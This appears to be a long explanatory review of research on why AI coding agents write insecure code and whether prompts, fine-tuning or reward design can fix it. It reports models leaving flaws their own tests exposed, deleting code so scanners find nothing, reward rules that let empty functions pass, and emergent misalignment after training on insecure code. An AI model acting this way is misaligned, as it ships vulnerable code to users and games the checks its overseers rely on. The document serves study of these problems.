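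In one task from OpenSC, which is software for smart cards, the agent had to add a two-byte identifier to the end of a path, and another file in the project contained similar code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a bounds check only when that file had one, and the attack worked only when the check was missing. Over all 20 pairs, its pass rate was 91% when the neighbouring code was secure and 42% when it was insecure, the largest gap of the five models.

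Insecure neighbouring services made little difference if their flaws couldn't occur in the new service, so the agents were copying particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general.

This doesn't prove that the models knew the safer design, because a model with no understanding of memory safety could copy a check from a neighboring file as easily as it copies an omission. The results after the team added a sentence to the prompt are better evidence.

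| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure copies of the C and C++ projects |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate in the insecure copies rose from 42% to 68% with the reminder about best practices. The reminder doesn't mention memory or bounds checks, and the neighbouring code was as insecure as before. So in about 26 of every 100 attempts without the reminder, the model must have had the necessary knowledge and not used it. The 32 in every 100 attempts that still failed with the reminder could be due to ignorance or to a habit that one mild sentence doesn't change.

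The warning about existing bugs seems to make agents copy less from their neighbours, whether secure or insecure. In the web services, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models also gained less from secure neighbours with the warning than when they were told to follow the existing style. The style instruction had the opposite effect. It doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours from 4.5 to 9 points, so asking a model to match a project's conventions can make its code less secure.

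### Asking the agents afterwards

Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the models about vulnerable code they had written in the C and C++ projects. One question was "Review the implementation you just wrote. Does it contain any bugs?" The other was why the agent had written the code that way. Each question went to a separate copy of the conversation, so neither answer could influence the other.

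On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 worst, at 64.2%. In 76.5% of cases, the agents explained that they had followed other code, which contained a similar flaw. Both questions covered the same programs, so for at least 46.4% of them (69.9 + 76.5 − 100), the agent both found the flaw and attributed its choice to flawed code elsewhere.

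The first figure shows that the models could usually recognise the flaw in finished code, but it is much weaker evidence of what they knew while writing. Spotting a missing check in a few lines is easier than thinking of it during a larger task, and being asked about bugs gives a model reason to suspect one. The study also doesn't report how often the agents would have named the same flaw in code that didn't have it. If an agent also reports a missing bounds check in half of all secure programs, finding 70% of the real ones is weaker evidence that it can recognise the flaw.

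The second figure has a different weakness, which is that an agent asked to explain itself can reread the conversation, notice the similar file and cite it as a reason, whether or not it was the cause. Here the explanation is probably right, because when the experimenters changed the neighbouring code, the agents' code changed too.

The agents' closing messages suggest that they seldom had the flaw in mind when they finished. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three models never did. An agent could notice a flaw without mentioning it, though, and the researchers could read the private reasoning of only one model, GLM 5.3.

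In some cases, the model clearly had the knowledge while it was working. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts study 120 failed attempts by six models. Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes exposed a security problem, which the model then left unfixed because it decided the test was too strict. Wang and Zhang's agent similarly judged a broken requirement "likely acceptable". A model that does this needs to learn to act on warnings it already has.

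### Which version a model finds more probable

Another approach skips the writing and measures how probable a model finds each of two existing texts. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(*x*) = log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)

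*Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, for the 2026 ICST conference on software testing) applied this to 2,422 real vulnerabilities and their fixes. It used six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, all small by current standards and none trained to follow instructions. Its main claim is that models favour insecure code in about 92% of cases.

The 92% figure includes every pair for which at least one of three measures favoured the vulnerable version. The measures were total probability, average probability per token, and how certain the model was about each next token.

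| Measure | Pairs favouring the vulnerable version |
|---|---|
| Total probability | About 84% |
| Probability per token | About 25% |
| Certainty about the next token | About 25% |
| At least one of the three | About 92% |

The first two rows give opposite results, and the main reason is probably length. The patched versions were 71 to 136 tokens longer on average, depending on how the model splits text, and every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1. Suppose a vulnerable version has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.4 each, and the patched one has 170 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The patch as a whole is then more than 100 billion times less probable, even though each of its tokens is more probable.

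Melo and colleagues reply that the number of extra tokens barely correlates with which version wins. But the correlation would also be close to zero if even a short addition were enough to make the patch lose, because patches with 20 extra tokens and patches with 200 would both lose. The per-token measure isn't neutral either, since added lines often reuse names from nearby code and are easy to predict.

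They also argue that the total decides which version a model would write. But a model writes one token at a time, so the choice depends mostly on the first token where the versions differ and much less on the length of what follows.

Pairs of equal length avoid most of these problems. One of the paper's examples is a fix to NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, that moves a bounds check ahead of the code it protects. Both versions come to 187 tokens. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gave the vulnerable version a log probability of −300.22 and the patched version −305.13, which makes the vulnerable one about 136 times (e⁴·⁹¹) more probable. In this pair at least, the model does favor the vulnerable version. A result for all the equal-length pairs would be more informative than the 92%.

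### Whether older code is simply more common

The vulnerable version of a program is always older than the fixed one. It may have been public for years before anyone fixed it, and other projects may have copied it. A model could then favour it because it appeared more often in the training data, regardless of security.

Melo and colleagues didn't measure how often each version appeared, but two of their results make it unlikely that verbatim copies explain most of the preference. A model that had memorised the old NumPy code would predict nearly every token correctly, but DeepSeek-Coder was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. And if models simply knew the older texts better, they should have found them easier to predict token by token, but the newer version was easier in three pairs out of four.

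A looser form of the objection still applies, which is that programs that leave out a check may be so common that a model learns to leave it out even if it has never seen this particular program. A good test would be to run the same measures on ordinary edits of similar age and length that are unrelated to security. If models preferred the older version in 84% of those as well, the preference would not be specific to security edits.

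Memorized code seems to influence what current models write. Wu and colleagues' experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its flaw. If models choose flawed designs because those designs are common in training data, the cause looks more like habit than ignorance of safer designs.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers look for this knowledge in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether code is vulnerable.

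*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) reports on probes of eight code models, tested on pairs of C programs. The probes reliably ranked which of two versions was riskier, but they did badly on single pieces of code. They scored a randomly chosen vulnerable program as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This may help explain how a model can pick the better of two designs and still write the worse one, because a model that is writing code usually has only one version in its context.

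Probes can also run while a model writes code. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025), a probe detects signs of a particular kind of flaw, and the method then shifts the model's internal state towards secure code. The paper treats this as proof that internal states hold more information than the output reveals. But a probe can detect a pattern that the model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of usable knowledge than a change in what the model writes after a reminder.

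### Reminders and named flaws

Wu and colleagues ran the most recent test of a plain reminder. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mention security. Without a reminder, the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 25.1% of tasks. They then repeated every task with four of the other models, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

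| Model | Correct-and-secure rate with the reminder | Change | Change in the share that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | +21.5 points | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.2% | +16.9 points | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 37.6% | +15.6 points | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1% | +1.1 points | −3.2 points |

With the reminder, the secure share of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs rose from about 28% to 53%, so roughly a quarter of them were vulnerable but would have been secure if the model had been reminded. The reminder had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could mean that the model lacks the knowledge. The experts found that it had the largest gaps in basic defences. The size of the effect also depends on the tasks, since a similar reminder helped much less in Kabanov's tests.

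Reminding a model to write secure code helps only if the model can work out which risk applies. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) describe a task to produce a welcome message for a web page. The model QwQ 32B put the user's name into the page unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. When the researchers asked for secure code, it missed this risk and instead stripped the spaces from the ends of the name, which stops no attack.

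If the prompt names the flaw, the model doesn't have to notice it unaided. A model that succeeds only when the flaw is named has trouble noticing it. If the model still fails, it probably doesn't know the repair or can't fit it into the program. Wang and colleagues found that naming the flaw worked better than any other prompt they tried with QwQ 32B on short functions.

It helped much less on larger tasks with an older model. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three prompts to test Claude 4 Sonnet on features in real projects.

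| Prompt | Worked | Worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks likely flaws from a list, then writes | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the agent knew which kind of flaw to avoid, nearly three-quarters of its working answers were vulnerable, which suggests that it lacked the skill to write secure code. When it picked from the list, it chose about seven kinds of flaw per task, but still left out the right one in a third of the cases where its answer was correct and secure. Newer models may be better at both identifying the relevant flaw and avoiding it.

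### Planning and longer reasoning

A planning stage gives the model time to think about risks before it writes code. Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Each model built a small document portal twice, once directly and once in plan mode, in which the agent proposes a design and waits for approval.

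All six portals used placeholders in their database queries, which prevents SQL injection, but they also let any logged-in user open anyone else's documents. During planning, the agents asked about frameworks and hosting but never about who should be able to see a file.

Datadog found no meaningful link between plan mode and security. Planning removed a fault in GPT-5.5's portal that could leak password-reset codes. But Composer's planned version used a publicly visible signing key if the owner forgot to set one, the same mistake as version C's default key. With one run per model and mode, differences like these could easily be chance, so the agreement among all six portals is better evidence.

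The prompt described a portal where people upload, search and comment on files, and it didn't say that documents were private. At least two of the agents checked ownership before deleting a document but not before showing it, so they knew how to write the check. They may have assumed that every user could read every document. The prompt left open who could read a document, and the agents decided without asking.

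Planning does seem to help when the plan is about attacks, like the threat models in Kabanov's tests.

Longer reasoning has a similar limit. Wu and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting, and the best scored only 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 wrote the most secure code of the six models in the fewest steps, and three of the others took about twice as many. For most models, secure and vulnerable answers took about the same number of steps. The models spent most of their extra reasoning on making the program work. Kimi-K3, for example, wrote 33 checks of its own for a feature that imports files, and none caught the security flaw.

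### What a reminder costs

Developers could add a one-sentence security reminder to every request, but the usual objection is that reminders make models worse at ordinary programming. Wang and colleagues found that a security prompt lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini by 4.1 points and o3 by 6.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. With Zhao and colleagues' longer procedure, in which the agent picked likely flaws from a list, the share of Claude 4 Sonnet's code that worked fell by 7 points.

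These results are for models from 2025, and the drop in working programs now looks smaller. In Wu and colleagues' test, the change in the share of working programs ranged from −3.2 to +2.5 percentage points and averaged −0.4. The largest drop amounts to 14 of 450 tasks in a single run and may be due to chance.

The newer test doesn't fully replace the older ones because every task in it had a security flaw to avoid, while most LiveCodeBench puzzles have none. A security reminder may do more harm on those puzzles. The model might reject unusual but valid input, or spend its effort on an attack that can't happen. Running LiveCodeBench on current models with and without the reminder would settle this and take little compute.

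### Habit, data flow and unstated rules

The reminder affected some kinds of flaw far more than others. For the three models that responded well, the correct-and-secure rate reached about 50% on memory errors, path handling and deserialisation (turning stored data back into a program's objects). Without the reminder, the rates across all six models were 34%, 24% and 19% respectively. These flaws seem to come largely from habit, since the models could often write the protection when reminded. Each protection is also local: checking a length, resolving a path, or choosing the safe way to load a file.

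The best model's uneven results fit this reading. Wu and colleagues tested each vulnerability with tasks of three sizes, from filling in a function to rebuilding a set of files. The best model avoided the flaw at all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities, so its ability to write a defence in one task did not guarantee that it would write one in another.

Even with the reminder, two kinds of flaw were still among the flaws that models avoided least often. One is information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold. Without the reminder, one of 144 attempts avoided it. The other is server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to fetch an address inside its owner's private network. Three of 126 attempts avoided that.

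Request forgery partly fits Veracode's explanation that models lose track of where data comes from. To prevent it, a model has to notice that a stranger supplied the address, perhaps several files away. It also has to know which destinations are off limits, which it can't learn by tracing the data. Wu and colleagues' results don't separate these two requirements. Agents that rebuilt many files were at least as secure as those that filled in one function, perhaps because they had designed the data's whole route themselves. But they also had fewer flaws in the surrounding code to imitate. A cleaner experiment would tell models which values come from strangers and nothing else about security. If request forgery then became rare, the problem would be that models lose track of where data comes from.

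Information exposure and the open document portals look more like missing rules. So does a failure in Tenzai's test, where three of the five agents allowed products with negative prices, according to SecurityWeek. Any of these models can write the one line needed to reject a negative number. The rule for prices is common sense, but the rule for documents often depends on the owner. Training can teach a model to keep files private until somebody decides otherwise, or to ask who should see them, but it can't teach what a particular owner wants.

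## Whether fine-tuning can make the safer design the default

A reminder helps only if somebody adds it to the prompt. Fine-tuning for security aims to change what a model writes without a reminder, so that the request "return an uploaded file to its owner" produces version B. Researchers have mostly used supervised fine-tuning on secure programs or preference training on pairs of programs.

### From repaired programs to synthetic pairs

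In 2023, Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published SVEN, one of the first methods for training models to write secure code. They trained it on code from before and after real vulnerability fixes. SVEN leaves the model's own weights unchanged and learns an extra set of numbers that steers the model towards secure code. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), a master's thesis from York University, reports that SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% on CodeGen-2.7B, a small early model.

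SafeCoder followed in 2024 and changed the weights themselves. It trained the model on secure and vulnerable programs, along with ordinary programming examples to preserve the model's general ability. Later that year, ProSec used preference training on vulnerable programs paired with fixed versions. It generated this data with language models instead of searching public projects for old fixes.

Wang and colleagues point out that security data of this kind is expensive and covers few kinds of flaw. A newer paper, *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026), still focuses its main evaluation on the nine main kinds of flaw in its training pairs, a tiny part of MITRE's catalogue.

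### Security gained by deleting code

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, retested SVEN and SafeCoder, along with two methods that don't retrain the model. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of each token, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The team ran unit tests and three static scanners on the same programs, using two sets of more than 1,000 tasks each.

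All four methods broke many programs that had worked without them. In the worst combination of model and tasks, SVEN broke 77% of the working programs, SafeCoder 84%, CodeGuard+ 80% and PromSec 77%.

One task was to create several text files in a folder, write a random digit in each and return to the start of each file. DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program that worked but accepted any folder path, including one outside the intended area. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote little more than the import lines and the function's opening line. A scanner finds no flaw in such a program, just as it would find none in a download endpoint that always returns "not found".

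The trained models also often deleted code. Dai and colleagues inspected cases where DeepSeek-Coder's program went from vulnerable but working to secure but broken after training. The model had removed the relevant code in 75% of the 69 cases with SVEN and 60% of the 20 cases with SafeCoder.

Earlier studies had missed this because they measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. The security tasks mostly had no unit tests, so an empty function counted as secure. The function tasks were simple and rarely involved a security choice, so the model was unlikely to delete code there. A method could therefore score well on both sets while producing few programs that were both secure and functional.

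Dai and colleagues used small, old models, and the figures above are worst cases. Some of the loss may be chance, since a model that solves a task once can fail it on a second attempt, but chance doesn't explain the deleted code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) also reports that earlier training methods lowered a combined score for security and function by 14% to 54%.

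### What a preference pair teaches

The mathematics of preference training helps explain how a model can learn to avoid a vulnerable program without learning to write a good replacement. ProSec used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example consists of a request *x*, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For the file service, *x* is the one-line specification, version B is the preferred answer and version A is the rejected one. Training adjusts the model to reduce

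loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( *π*(B | *x*) / *π*₀(B | *x*) ) − log( *π*(A | *x*) / *π*₀(A | *x*) ) ] ),

averaged over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

- *π*(B | *x*) is the probability that the model in training writes version B in response to *x*.
- *π*₀(B | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- *β* is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy.
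- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The first logarithm measures how much more likely version B has become since training began, and the second does the same for version A. At the start, the model is identical to its copy, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.693.

Suppose training makes B three times as likely and A half as likely. The difference between the logarithms is log 3 − log ½ = log 6, or about 1.79. With *β* = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.608 because the model has moved in the intended direction.

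Suppose instead that B becomes half as likely and A becomes a twelfth as likely. The difference is log ½ − log 1/12, which is also log 6, so the loss is again 0.608. But the model now writes both versions less often, and the formula doesn't determine what it writes instead, which could be an even better endpoint or an empty function. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a term that rewards the probability of B itself, or by mixing in ordinary programming examples, as SafeCoder did.

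### Pairs that differ only in security

Versions A and B make a poor training pair because they differ in length as well as security, with two lines of code in A and eight in B. The frozen copy corrects for longer programs starting out less probable, but the model can still reduce the loss by making all long programs more likely. If the secure program is longer in 95 of 100 pairs, a model that learns only to prefer longer programs will rank 95 of them correctly. It may then add useless checks, or error handling like version C's, which hides a missing key.

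Both programs also have to work. If the rejected program fails the functional tests, the model may learn only that working code is better. Sivapiran's pairs matched a program that passed its tests with one that failed. This is a sensible way to teach correctness, but it can't isolate a preference for security.

A better pair for the ownership check would start from version B and change one line.

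```python
# Preferred
if record is None or record.owner != user:

# Rejected
if record is None:
```

The two versions are identical except for the code that determines whether a second user can download the file, and both pass the ordinary tests. In another pair, one version could lack only the path check. When it is harder to match the versions this closely, a variant called localised preference optimisation concentrates the comparison on the tokens that matter for security, so the model has less opportunity to learn from differences in length or comments.

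Because the formula includes the request, the same two programs can be ranked in opposite orders for different requests. If the specification says that any logged-in user may open the file, the shorter condition is the right one. A script that renames photos once should rank above a longer script with pointless checks. Locking accounts after failed logins might suit a payroll service but not an auction site. Pairs like these could teach a model when to apply a secure default and when not to. The security pairs described above don't teach this, because the preferred program is whichever one lacks the flaw.

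### Preferences learned from a scanner

In a controlled experiment, *Beyond Passing Tests* trained two of Google's open Gemma 4 models on pairs of programs that both passed their tests. The preferred program in each pair was the one in which scanners reported fewer problems. The experiment separately trained the models to imitate working programs with no reported problems.

The trained models wrote four programs per task. The system discarded those that failed the example tests in the prompt and, of the rest, kept the one with the fewest scanner findings. The untrained model's programs went through the same selection, so the last three rows below are a fair comparison for the 31-billion-parameter model.

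| Gemma 4 31B | Programs with a security finding from a scanner | Correct and secure, short functions | Correct and secure, whole applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| Untrained, best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Imitation, best of four | 32.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference pairs, best of four | 28.5% | 54.8% | 39.4% |

Preference training clearly reduced scanner findings, but in exploit tests it did not significantly improve on selecting from four answers by the model without that training. The result was similar for the smaller Gemma model, whose correct-and-secure rate on short functions rose from 50.4% to 56.4%, within the margin of error of about 8 points.

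The labels are a likely reason, because one of the three scanners was Pylint, which mainly checks style and common programming mistakes. A program could therefore be labelled the better of a pair for being tidier. The experiment also trained only a small add-on to each model, and training all the weights might have had a larger effect. So the experiment doesn't rule out better results from pairs that people or exploit tests have matched and labelled for security.

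Sivapiran's results suggest that preference training can change qualities of code that the prompt doesn't ask for, although this experiment measured readability, style and similar qualities, not security. It covered five small models and their instruction-tuned versions, with a language model rating the code out of 10. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B improved from 5.42 to 6.53 with DPO, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B stayed at 7.59. CodeLlama 7B's instruction-tuned version fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Its base version improved by 75% with another preference method, but only from 0.48 to 0.84. The effect of training depended heavily on the starting model, so one good result is weak evidence that a method will work on another model.

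### Teaching a model to look for flaws

SecPI, the fine-tuning method that Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, trains on reasoning as well as code. It is for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The training has three stages:

1. A language model searches a general set of programming tasks for those where a plausible solution could contain a vulnerability. From a tenth of a collection of 487,000 tasks, it selected 1,327.
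2. A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each task under a detailed security prompt. The prompt tells it to list the kinds of flaw that might apply, draft working code, check the draft against the list and revise it.
3. The target model trains on the original task, the teacher's reasoning and the final code, with the security prompt removed. It learns to produce the security reasoning in response to an ordinary request.

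For the download endpoint, the teacher's reasoning might list path traversal and missing authorization, then add a check for each. After training, the model should consider both even when the request doesn't mention security. The detailed prompt doesn't specify which flaw applies, so the teacher has to work that out too.

Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100, about half of which went to producing the reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested four models before and after training, using prompts that didn't mention security. The first two columns of results show how often the code was both correct and secure, and the last shows the share of general programming puzzles solved.

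| Model | CWEVAL (short functions) | BaxBench (whole applications) | LiveCodeBench (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 46.9% → 54.1% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 29.6% → 37.1% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B | 40.8% → 49.2% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

All four models improved on both security benchmarks. General coding ability fell by about 7 points in two models and rose by about 2 in the others.

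Fewer programs also seem to have worked on the security tasks after training. For QwQ 32B on CWEVAL, the share of correct programs that were secure rose from 57.5% to 87.5%, and the share of all programs that were both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. Dividing the second share by the first gives the approximate share of programs that worked, which fell from 84% to 71%.

| Out of 100 programs by QwQ 32B | Before | After |
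|---|---|---|
| Worked and were secure | 48 | 62 |
| Worked but were vulnerable | 36 | 9 |
| Did not work | 16 | 29 |

By the same calculation, the share of working programs fell by 5 to 11 points in the other three models. This is still a good tradeoff for many users, because broken programs are easier to notice than vulnerable ones, but the secure share alone overstates SecPI's benefit.

Developers could use the detailed prompt instead of training the model. On CWEVAL, that prompt raised the untrained QwQ 32B to 60.7%, only 1.5 points below the trained model, without changing its score on general puzzles. Training did produce a higher secure share, 87.5% compared with 77.6%, and it helped on whole applications, where the prompt left the rate at 18.4%. For short functions, though, the main advantage of training is that the model chooses the safer design even if nobody adds the prompt.

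### What SecPI adds to the model

Several further experiments suggest that SecPI mainly teaches models a habit of looking for flaws. When QwQ 32B trained on its own reasoning instead of DeepSeek R1's, its correct-and-secure rate on CWEVAL still rose by 8.6 points, and it lost only 3.6 points on general puzzles. The gain must have come from abilities QwQ already had, because no stronger model taught it. Training on R1's reasoning added another 5.4 points.

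The teacher's reasoning also matters. Naming the correct flaw works well as a prompt, but when the teacher was prompted this way to produce training answers, it took the flaw as given and skipped the search for it. Models trained on those answers did much worse than models trained on answers from the ordinary SecPI prompt. A dataset of excellent secure programs could have the same weakness if it never shows how to recognise when a protection is needed.

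Realistic tasks helped even when they had no obvious security risk. Training on them raised the correct-and-secure rate by 7.6 points, compared with 14 for the security-relevant tasks. Training on contest puzzles lowered the rate by 2.3 points. The amount of data mattered less than the kind of task, because most of the improvement came from the first 437 examples.

*SoK* (2026) provides separate evidence that security training changes models' behaviour more than their knowledge. It tested models on 6,382 questions about secure coding practices. A version of Qwen2.5 14B trained with SafeCoder scored within 1 point of the original model on each group of questions.

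### Transfer to new languages and flaws

A default is much more useful if it covers flaws that the training data left out. SecPI's training programs were all in Python, but the models also improved in C, C++, Go and JavaScript, so the habit of checking for flaws evidently doesn't depend on Python. Across these languages, the correct-and-secure rate rose by 14 points for QwQ 32B and by 4.5 to 6.1 points for the other models.

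Wang and colleagues also divided flaws into two groups, injection flaws, in which a program passes untrusted text to something that interprets it, and memory errors and similar faults. They trained QwQ 32B on tasks from one group and tested it on the other. Security improved whichever group they trained on, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the published figures conflict.

The paper's abstract gives a gain of 9.9% on memory errors after training on injection flaws, while its table gives 8.9 points. The table also lists 73.3% of programs as both correct and secure, but only 51.3% of correct programs as secure. These two figures can't both be right, because if 73 of 100 programs are both correct and secure, at least 73% of the correct ones must be secure.

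The two labels may be reversed. Swapping them would remove the contradiction, but the share of working programs on memory tasks would then have risen from about 39% to 70%, which is odd because SecPI lowered that share on CWEVAL as a whole. The experiment supports some transfer between very different flaws, but the particular figures are uncertain until the team corrects the table.

### Whole applications and stronger models

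SecPI's gains were much smaller on whole applications, tested with BaxBench, than on short functions. The original models did so badly on BaxBench that Wang and colleagues first trained them on its format, then measured SecPI's effect from that new baseline. QwQ 32B gained 3.6 points, or about 14 of the benchmark's 392 tasks. The paper advises caution about differences this small.

*SoK* found the opposite pattern for SafeCoder. On short functions, the correct-and-secure rate of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 41.2% to 40.3%, a difference of one task. On whole applications, it rose from 3.8% to 8.4%, or about 18 more applications. Some of this gain came from better programming in general, since the share of working applications also rose, from 12.8% to 17.1%. With one attempt per task, the results are too uncertain to show that SafeCoder works better on larger programs.

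The SafeCoder model also made mistakes that looked like good security practice. In one task, it had to put a user's text into a header, one of the lines of information that a web server sends before a page. An attacker can insert extra headers by adding line breaks to the text. The model checked only that the text was valid Unicode, the standard encoding for characters. Line breaks are valid Unicode, so the attack still worked. Training a model to prefer programs that contain checks can produce this kind of code unless the training examples also show what each check must stop.

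None of these experiments fine-tuned a frontier model. The largest model they trained was Llama 70B, and outside researchers can't freely retrain the leading closed models, so the best evidence about frontier models is indirect. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct and secure applications in 56% to 59% of BaxBench tasks without special prompting, compared with 33% for Gemma 4 31B without fine-tuning. Switching to a stronger model made a bigger difference than any of the fine-tuning.

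General progress in coding models hasn't made secure code a reliable default, however. On SusVibes, where agents build features in real projects, the frontier models still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten tasks. Model developers may already train for security, but outsiders can't tell how much this helps without results for the same model before and after that training.

Even BaxBench tests only part of a design. It gives the model a framework and a detailed description of the endpoints, so it provides little evidence about whether training would make a model choose a safer framework, separate an administrator service from a public one, or ask who should be able to see a document. A good test would leave those decisions to the model and include attacks on the finished system.

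### Effects outside code

Fine-tuning on code can also change how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and received a vulnerable program with no warning. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

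In another version of the experiment, the programs were equally vulnerable, but the user asked for them for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. The harmful effect therefore seems to come from training a model to deceive or endanger its users, not from the vulnerable code alone.

This matters for preference training because every pair contains a vulnerable program. Training on a correctly labelled pair makes the model less likely to write that program, so Betley's result gives no direct reason to expect harm. Reversed labels would be more dangerous because they would train the model to give users vulnerable code without a warning. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* deliberately trains a second version of each model on vulnerable programs as part of its method. Developers who do this should test the final model's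 general behaviour as well as its code.

Training on secure code can help repair misalignment caused by training on insecure code. OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to bring its rate of misaligned answers back to zero on their test.

There is no good evidence that training on secure code makes an ordinary model behave better in general. Betley's team also trained GPT-4o on secure programs and found no misalignment, but the original model had shown none on those questions either, so it had no room to improve. A fair experiment would need a test on which the starting model sometimes behaves badly, for example by giving advice that suits the user but puts other people at risk. It would compare training on secure programs with training on equally good programs that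 involve no security choice.

Secure-coding studies rarely look for wider effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that only 15 of 124 studies of training methods measured any quality of the code other than whether it worked and the quality they were trying to improve. Wang and colleagues tested SecPI on general programming puzzles but not on conversation, and they didn't measure whether it adds needless protections to harmless scripts.

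## How a reward can choose among programs that all pass the tests

Preference training needs somebody to supply a better and a worse program, while reinforcement learning gives a score, called the reward, to programs that the model writes itself. Functional tests can't distinguish version A of the download endpoint from version B, so developers also need a measure of security and a rule for combining it with the test results. Some obvious rules reward programs that are safe only because they do nothing.

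### Scoring a group of programs

Many recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several programs for one task, each program gets a reward, and training calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (program's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far apart the rewards are. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. Only reward differences within the group matter, so adding 10 to every reward would not change any program's advantage.

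Suppose the model writes four download endpoints, one for each combination of working or broken and safe or vulnerable. A program can earn one point for passing the functional tests and one for resisting attack. The table shows each program's reward under four rules, with its advantage in brackets.

| Program | Add the points | Count security only if the tests pass | Multiply the points | Strict priority |
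|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working and safe | 2 (+1.4) | 2 (+1.5) | 1 (+1.7) | 3 (+1.3) |
| Working and vulnerable | 1 (0) | 1 (+0.3) | 0 (−0.6) | 2 (+0.4) |
| Broken and safe | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.9) | 0 (−0.6) | 1 (−0.4) |
| Broken and vulnerable | 0 (−1.4) | 0 (−0.9) | 0 (−0.6) | 0 (−1.3) |

If the reward adds the test and security scores, an endpoint that always returns "not found" ties with version A, which works but is vulnerable. Counting security only when the tests pass gives version A the higher reward of the two. The mean reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so version A's advantage is (1 − 0.75) / 0.83 = 0.3, and training still makes version A a little more likely.

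This is less harmful than it looks, because a program's advantage depends on the rest of its group. If one of the broken programs were working and safe instead, the rewards would be 2, 2, 1 and 0, and version A's advantage would be −0.3. Training under this rule therefore favours any working program at first, then penalises vulnerable ones as safe ones become common.

Multiplying the test score by the safety score never makes a vulnerable program more likely when its group includes a working, safe one. But it gives version A the same zero as a program that crashes. If the model can't yet write a safe version, every reward is zero, so the model doesn't learn to pass the tests either.

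Strict priority ranks every working program above every broken one and uses security only to break ties. The second rule already does this for working programs, but strict priority also ranks the broken ones by security, which can backfire. If all four programs are broken and one is an empty function, strict priority gives the empty function an advantage of 1.7, whereas the second rule gives all four zero.

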